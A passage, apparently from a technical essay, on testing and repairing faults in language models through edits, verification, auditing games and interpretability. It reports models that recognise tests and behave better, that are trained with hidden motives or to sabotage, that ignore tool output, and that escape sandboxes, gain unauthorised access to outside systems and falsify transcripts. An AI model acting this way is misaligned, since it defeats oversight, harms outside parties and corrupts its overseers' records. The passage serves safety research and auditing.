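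These remedies must be compared when they fix the fault equally often, because most methods do more damage as they become more effective. Suppose that gentle steering fixes 60% of the failing prompts and damages 1% of other answers, while fine-tuning fixes 95% and damages 3%. Strengthening the steering until it also fixes 95% may raise its damage to 8%, which is worse than fine-tuning. For a fair comparison, the engineer should tune every method on a separate set of prompts until each fixes the same share, then measure the damage on the test sets. If one method never reaches the target, the engineer can report that, compare the others at the target, and compare every method at the highest success rate they all reach. Random features seldom fix anything, so the engineer matches them by the size of the change instead.

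### How many tests are enough

Suppose an engineer runs n independent tests and sees no regressions. The 95% upper limit on the regression rate is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an edited model passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, since a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. At a million requests a day, 300 clean tests therefore can't rule out about 10,000 failures a day.

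A limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean tests, and still allows 100 failures a day. Any failure during testing raises the number required:

| Failures seen | Tests for a limit of 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

At this scale another model has to grade most of the answers, and its mistakes affect the limit. If the grader detects only 80% of regressions, an upper limit of 1% on the detected regression rate means an upper limit of 1.25% on the actual rate.

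The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Engineers usually write prompts from templates, and prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, a common approximation is:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 300 prompts from 30 templates are equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent tests. The upper limit is then 5.3% rather than 1%. If the prompts from each template always succeed or fail together, there are 30 independent tests, and the limit is 9.5%. Adding templates therefore lowers the limit more than adding prompts to each template.

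The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, so a test on thirty thousand exam questions provides no limit for a model used mainly to write emails. The limit also applies only if the engineer chose the edit before the test. An engineer who tries 50 edits on the same test set and keeps the best one runs the same risk of false discoveries as in the search for features, and needs to check that edit on a final set not used to test any of the 50.

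### Retesting after the model changes

Further training can remove an edit, even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models lost edited facts after training on data that mentioned neither the subject nor the answer. How much they lost depended on both the editing method and the training task.

The largest study is by Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, who tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. The table shows the success scores of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE before and after the models learned to answer common-sense questions:

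| Model | After editing | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

GPT-J kept nearly all its edits through full fine-tuning, while the other two models lost most of theirs, so results from one model don't reliably predict results from another. AlphaEdit's edits generally faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit is designed to store new facts in little-used directions, which later training can overwrite without increasing its own loss.

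Freezing the edited layers during later training didn't protect the edits. On Llama 2 with 100 CounterFact edits, success fell from 96% to 72% when only the other layers were trained. The paper concludes that freezing layers is worse than training all of them, which left 98% of the edits working. But in its main results for the same model, editor and number of edits, that figure is between 48% and 66%, so the comparison is unreliable.

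When an edit is lost, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. In one example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. The retest should check whether the model still gives the edited answer, not just whether the old one has returned.

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, can also affect an edit. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 and an edited weight of 0.34 both become 0.3, and the change disappears. An edit spread over many weights is safer. A change of 0.02 pushes about one weight in five past a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is still about 0.02, with some added noise. The engineer should run the acceptance tests on the quantized model if people will use that version.

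An old weight edit is useless for a new model trained from scratch, because the new network has different neurons and directions. What the engineer learned may still apply, as OpenAI's persona latents had recognisable counterparts in Llama and Qwen. It therefore makes sense to keep the contrast pairs, the test sets and the hypothesis about the cause, and to search for the feature again. If the new model was fine-tuned from the old one, the old neuron or direction is a good place to start, but it needs a new causal test, because Bhalla and colleagues found that a refusal direction had less effect after further training.

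### When the model recognizes the test

All of these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, as Claude Haiku 4.5 may have done when it recognized the blackmail scenario and refused.

A useless edit can look good if the model recognizes test prompts and behaves better on them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations, but recognizes 80% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those. Its measured failure rate is then 2%. If an edit leaves the fault in place but raises recognition to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, an apparent fourfold improvement, while the rate in real conversations stays at 10%. An edit could easily do this by accident, since a feature for suspicious or artificial situations may well stand out when good and bad runs are compared.

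Test prompts taken from real use, with personal details removed, give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The engineer can check the other test prompts by asking a second model to tell them apart from real ones. If it does much better than chance, the prompts contain clues. The engineer can also suppress features related to being tested, in both the original and the edited model, and see whether the improvement remains. The result is only suggestive, because the suppression may have side effects. The most direct evidence comes from releasing the edit to a small share of users and comparing how often the fault occurs with and without it.

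### Proof instead of sampling

A test checks one input, while a proof can cover every input in a region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form, with f for the network, X for the region and ψ for the requirement:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

Software called a verifier calculates the range of values that each neuron can take anywhere in the region. If even the worst outputs within those ranges meet the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier can split the region into smaller ones and try again until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

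The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that tracks only ranges adds two ranges of −2 to 2 and gets −4 to 4. Further layers widen the ranges again. Methods that track how each neuron depends on the input avoid this error but need much more memory. Verifying even simple networks is also NP-complete, and known exact methods can take exponentially more time as the network grows.

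Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual competition for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to vary. The networks closest to language models were two image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each and a sentence classifier with about 4,000. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

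Work on real language models has produced narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had described both heads as detecting repeated words. The new method allowed every number in the vectors representing the prompt to change by up to 0.0005. It certified that one head would keep attending most to the same token on all 60 prompts, but could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. This usefully distinguishes two heads that look alike on ordinary inputs. However, even changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't extend to replacing a word. Beyond the first layer, the guarantee also depends on an error estimate from samples, which makes it weaker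 than a strict proof.

Ladner and Althoff used regions large enough to include synonyms, but verifiers could not track such regions through all of GPT-2, so the two researchers analyzed each layer separately. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would stay in the top 20.

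A proof about an edit's side effects would have to compare the original model with the edited one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) compare a network with a circuit taken from it. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input, then prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. In principle, an engineer could do the same with a model and its edited version. So far they have applied the method only to image networks, where circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input.

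Proofs are feasible for much larger models when the question is easier. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that proves that two implementations of a language model are equivalent, which took less than six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could confirm that new serving software has not altered an edited model, but not that the edit works.

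### Compact proofs

Compact proofs use an explanation of the network to shorten the calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof based on this explanation uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

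| Proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyze the paths through the model separately | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head ranks numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Separating the paths cut the compute needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof in the table weakened it far more, because the explanation is only approximately true. For proofs of a given length, models that fitted the explanation better had stronger guarantees. Compact proofs can therefore also measure how good an explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them this way.

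*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the idea to small networks that learn operations from algebra. Earlier researchers believed they had explained these networks. The paper proposed a new explanation, which led to guarantees for a large fraction of them. The proofs failed for the others, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failures reflected a real gap in it.

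The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is noise. Each part of a network has small effects that no explanation covers, and a proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. In one of the proofs that Gross and colleagues tried, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. Engineers would also have to state the requirement formally, which they can do for "never outputs this token" but not for "doesn't flatter the user".

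An engineer can limit an edit's side effects without grading any answers by having the software apply the edit only when a detector's reading passes a threshold. Whenever the reading stays below the threshold, the edited model is identical to the original. The engineer can then count how often the detector fires on real requests. If it fires on 0.1% of them, the edit can cause side effects in at most 0.1%, and testing can concentrate on those. However, the fault remains wherever the detector misses it.

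## What happens when the whole loop is tested and used

Engineers rarely know the true cause of a real fault, so nobody can check their diagnosis against it. Researchers get around this by training a model to misbehave in a known way, giving it to an investigator who doesn't know what they did, and comparing the investigator's answer with the truth.

### Finding a planted fault

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which human teams investigated a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, report that it was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score responses during training. In these documents, the study listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further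 training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover the motive behind the odd habits. Three of the four teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Four teams are too few for a meaningful success rate, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, which are language models that question the target, use tools and report what they find. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes one that held hundreds of conversations in parallel with each target and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent investigated the model with the hidden motive. A sparse autoencoder helped it succeed, but only if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry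 that an autoencoder used this way may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

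| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

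The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper, which writes many varied prompts, they did no better than conversation.

The study covered five internal tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models taught by demonstration, with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. Where the training against confessing was stronger, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

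Sparse autoencoders did have one clear success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. But with two of the tools that use a helper model, the agent succeeded in 15.

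The agent often failed to use good evidence. On the model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and expect it may narrow as agents improve. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might well get more from the same features.

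### Reading the motive from activations

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, gave a clearer benefit. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the same model with the hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the descriptions and in less than 3% when it didn't, even if it had other tools for inspecting the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

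A tool that fails 85% of the time can still be useful if the engineer can repeat the investigation. At a success rate of 12%, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent runs is 1 − 0.88¹⁶, or 87%, and at 3% it is 39%. Even at 12%, the engineer would still have to recognise the one or two correct reports among about 14 wrong ones. Repetition helps less in AuditBench because its averages combine faults that the agent nearly always finds with others that it nearly always misses. Across the four models trained with each behaviour, the agent used conversation alone to find a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found excessive deference to users in only 17.

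These descriptions would probably be less useful for an unknown fault. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never reward models. An engineer who doesn't know the fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions also started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that training the autoencoder drew out what the model already knew. Drawing out that knowledge is enough to expose a hidden motive, but it is weaker evidence about what produced a particular response. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals,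 because the old rules ignored some valid findings. Rules written by people with no stake in the tool would be more convincing.

In this game, a plain search of the training data was the most effective way for the agent to find out what it didn't know. When it had only the data from the first stage of training, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. It did worse when it had all the data, because it expected the cause to be in the later stages and looked mainly there. An engineer who has the training data should search all of it before training an autoencoder.

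### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps in auditing games would also help with behaviours that nobody planted.

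Test results also depend on which fault is planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that give clinical advice, and gave an auditing agent 15 turns to find them. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Its success without internal tools was closely related to how readily a model put its bias into words (a rank correlation of 0.79). A benchmark full of models that readily do so will therefore make conversation look more effective than it would be against a fault that the model never puts into words.

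Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models and identified the three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, without accusing the other two. Random guessing on each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the result covers only the easier version of the problem.

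### From finding to repair

In all of these tests, the investigator succeeds by identifying the fault and doesn't have to fix it. The success rates are therefore an upper limit on how often the whole loop would work. If an agent finds the cause in 15% of runs and its repair works in 80% of those, the loop succeeds in 12% of runs.

Planted faults would suit a test of repair very well because the researchers still have the model from before they planted the fault. A perfect repair would make the faulty model behave like the original on every input. The researchers could measure side effects by counting differences between the repaired model and the original, without having to judge which answers are good. A benchmark could also give one team access to the model's internals and limit another to prompts and fine-tuning, then score both repairs on the same held-out inputs.

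OpenAI's work on the misaligned persona came closest to testing the whole loop, because it covered both the cause and a repair. But the researchers knew from the start which training had caused the misalignment, so they skipped the hardest part of the diagnosis. A little ordinary fine-tuning also worked at least as well as their edit. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for both auditing and steering, but in separate experiments.

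Ordinary training is becoming a stronger alternative to this method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to fix ten alignment failures, a category that includes deception and flattery. The best proposals significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved general ability. The agents needed a benchmark that measured each failure, but they didn't need to know where in the network the failure came from.

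### Audits before a release

Developers also use interpretability tools on models they are about to release, mostly to check whether their other tests are valid. In 2025, Anthropic's misalignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had simply become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts that announced a test and on prompts that announced a real user. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the model seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests.

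This edit fixed a problem with the test rather than the model, and it did not need to last. That makes it a good use of steering, since side effects matter less in a model that no customer will use. They still matter somewhat, because if subtracting the direction also weakened refusals, for example, the model would look more misaligned than it is. A comparison with random directions of the same size would help separate the intended effect from such side effects. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and is describing a competitor's work, so the praise is not self-interested, but the account is second-hand.

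Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs that it recognised a test in 16% of cases, though it never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations.

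These percentages depend on how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count. They describe the activations at 50 random tokens of a response and mark the response as aware if any description refers to a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The grader flagged two of 50 sampled ordinary coding sessions, and the researchers treat that 4% as the approximate noise level. Ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

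They then checked the measure by steering the model. It rose when they steered towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, though several of those differences were small enough to be chance. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned a test, because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response and missed the relevant passage. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

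The same audit shows how two interpretability tools can be used together for diagnosis. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of the tools it called. In one case, Anthropic rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead the user.

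An attribution graph supported the first part of this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and the model attended more to this earlier result than to the tool's when it wrote the answer. Examples in which the model reports a conflict between its own answer and a tool's would address this fault, but a model that planned to deceive might need a different remedy.

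Reading activations in this way takes too much compute to do everywhere. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Even for Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model than Opus, the reinforcement learning stage of training an autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### Investigations after an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could test them, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had connected them to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)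 blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since put significant work into the investigations, because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists two resulting assessments, including an October report on unintended actions in evaluations and internal use. The company is examining its own product, with no known correct answers to check its findings against, and it planned an independent review by the evaluator METR. The immediate remedies it announced in August were better containment and monitoring, which would limit the damage even if the diagnosis of the model were wrong.

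Investigators can analyse activations after the event because the model's weights and the text it processes determine them. If engineers have the same model and an accurate transcript, they can reproduce the activations almost exactly by running the transcript through the model again. An incident at OpenAI shows how both conditions can fail.

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports by METR and OpenAI. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Running a falsified transcript back through the model would produce activations for the altered text rather than the original, so an engineer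 who wants to rely on activations after such an incident has to record them as the model runs.

Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report, and concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. That may be right, though METR or OpenAI could have left out an analysis that found nothing useful. OpenAI says its existing monitor of models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if it had been running. If so, the simplest remedy was to turn on that monitor, which needs no access to activations.

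### Silico

Goodfire wants companies to use the loop routinely on their own models. In April 2026 it launched Silico, a platform for what it calls "intentional model design". Silico includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, and a health check that looks for problems in the model's internal representations, such as undertraining. Goodfire also promises to find and remove confounders and to diagnose failures before they reach users. Its product page gives no success rates to support these claims.

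In the one example Goodfire has quantified, boosting certain neurons made a model reverse its answer to a question about disclosure nine times in ten. The figure comes only from Goodfire, but if it is accurate, it is good evidence that the neurons can influence the answer. Using the boost as a repair would require the same tests as any other edit. An instruction to favour disclosure might reverse the answer every time, and permanently boosting the neurons might make the model disclose things it should keep private, such as a user's medical details.

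The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and the company discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. The talks show that a leading developer thinks the approach is worth pursuing, but not that it repairs models better than OpenAI's existing methods.

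### The dispute over aims

Goodfire claims more broadly that training can become precision engineering. Developers currently choose data, train a model and see what they get. If they could tell what a model would learn from each dataset and what each component does, they could correct a fault before it entered the model. The best support for this is the study of preference data described earlier, in which features predicted most of the overall changes in behaviour before training began. Cammarata adds that models may become easier to interpret as a by-product of ordinary progress. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

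The researcher Leonard Bereska has replied that Goodfire is adding "precision to the alchemy". His objection has merit. Engineers can calculate what a change to a bridge will do before they build it, but people who steer language models still can't reliably predict the side effects, even though they can now make much more precise changes than before. Even a neuron with a clear meaning can serve many purposes, so finding one doesn't remove this difficulty.

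Nanda argues that researchers should begin with a goal that matters, such as making a model behave as if it were not in a test, and find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They should stop judging their work by how completely it explains a model. Exploration is welcome, but Nanda's team tries to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything that such a task can confirm. The Sonnet 4.5 case is the main example of this approach, because subtracting one direction worked and years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing. Nanda also counts careful investigation of a model's behaviour as part of the job, even when it uses no internals. This is sound advice for someone with a fault to fix, and it agrees with the benchmarks that favour simple methods.

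Its weakness is that a fix chosen by its score on a task is only as good as the task. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding, and worked on experiments with weight-sparse transformers that show its potential value. Once the researchers understood how a small model counted brackets, they correctly predicted that it would fail on long lists. Testing on short lists would not have revealed this. Full understanding could therefore expose faults before anyone encounters them, which neither benchmarks nor steering vectors can be relied on to do. But weight-sparse models are far too expensive to replace ordinary ones, and even *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which asks for far less than full understanding, concedes that most current techniques struggle with large models acting in complex environments.

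Anthropic was long the most prominent supporter of the ambitious approach. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may be becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team still does some basic research. Its main applied goals are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't express and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

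Tools that turn activations into text are central to this plan, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. But Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That standard may be stricter than debugging requires. An engineer can check a description against the transcript or with a causal test, so a false one wastes only the time spent checking it. If a monitor misses a dangerous action, there may be no later chance to prevent the harm.
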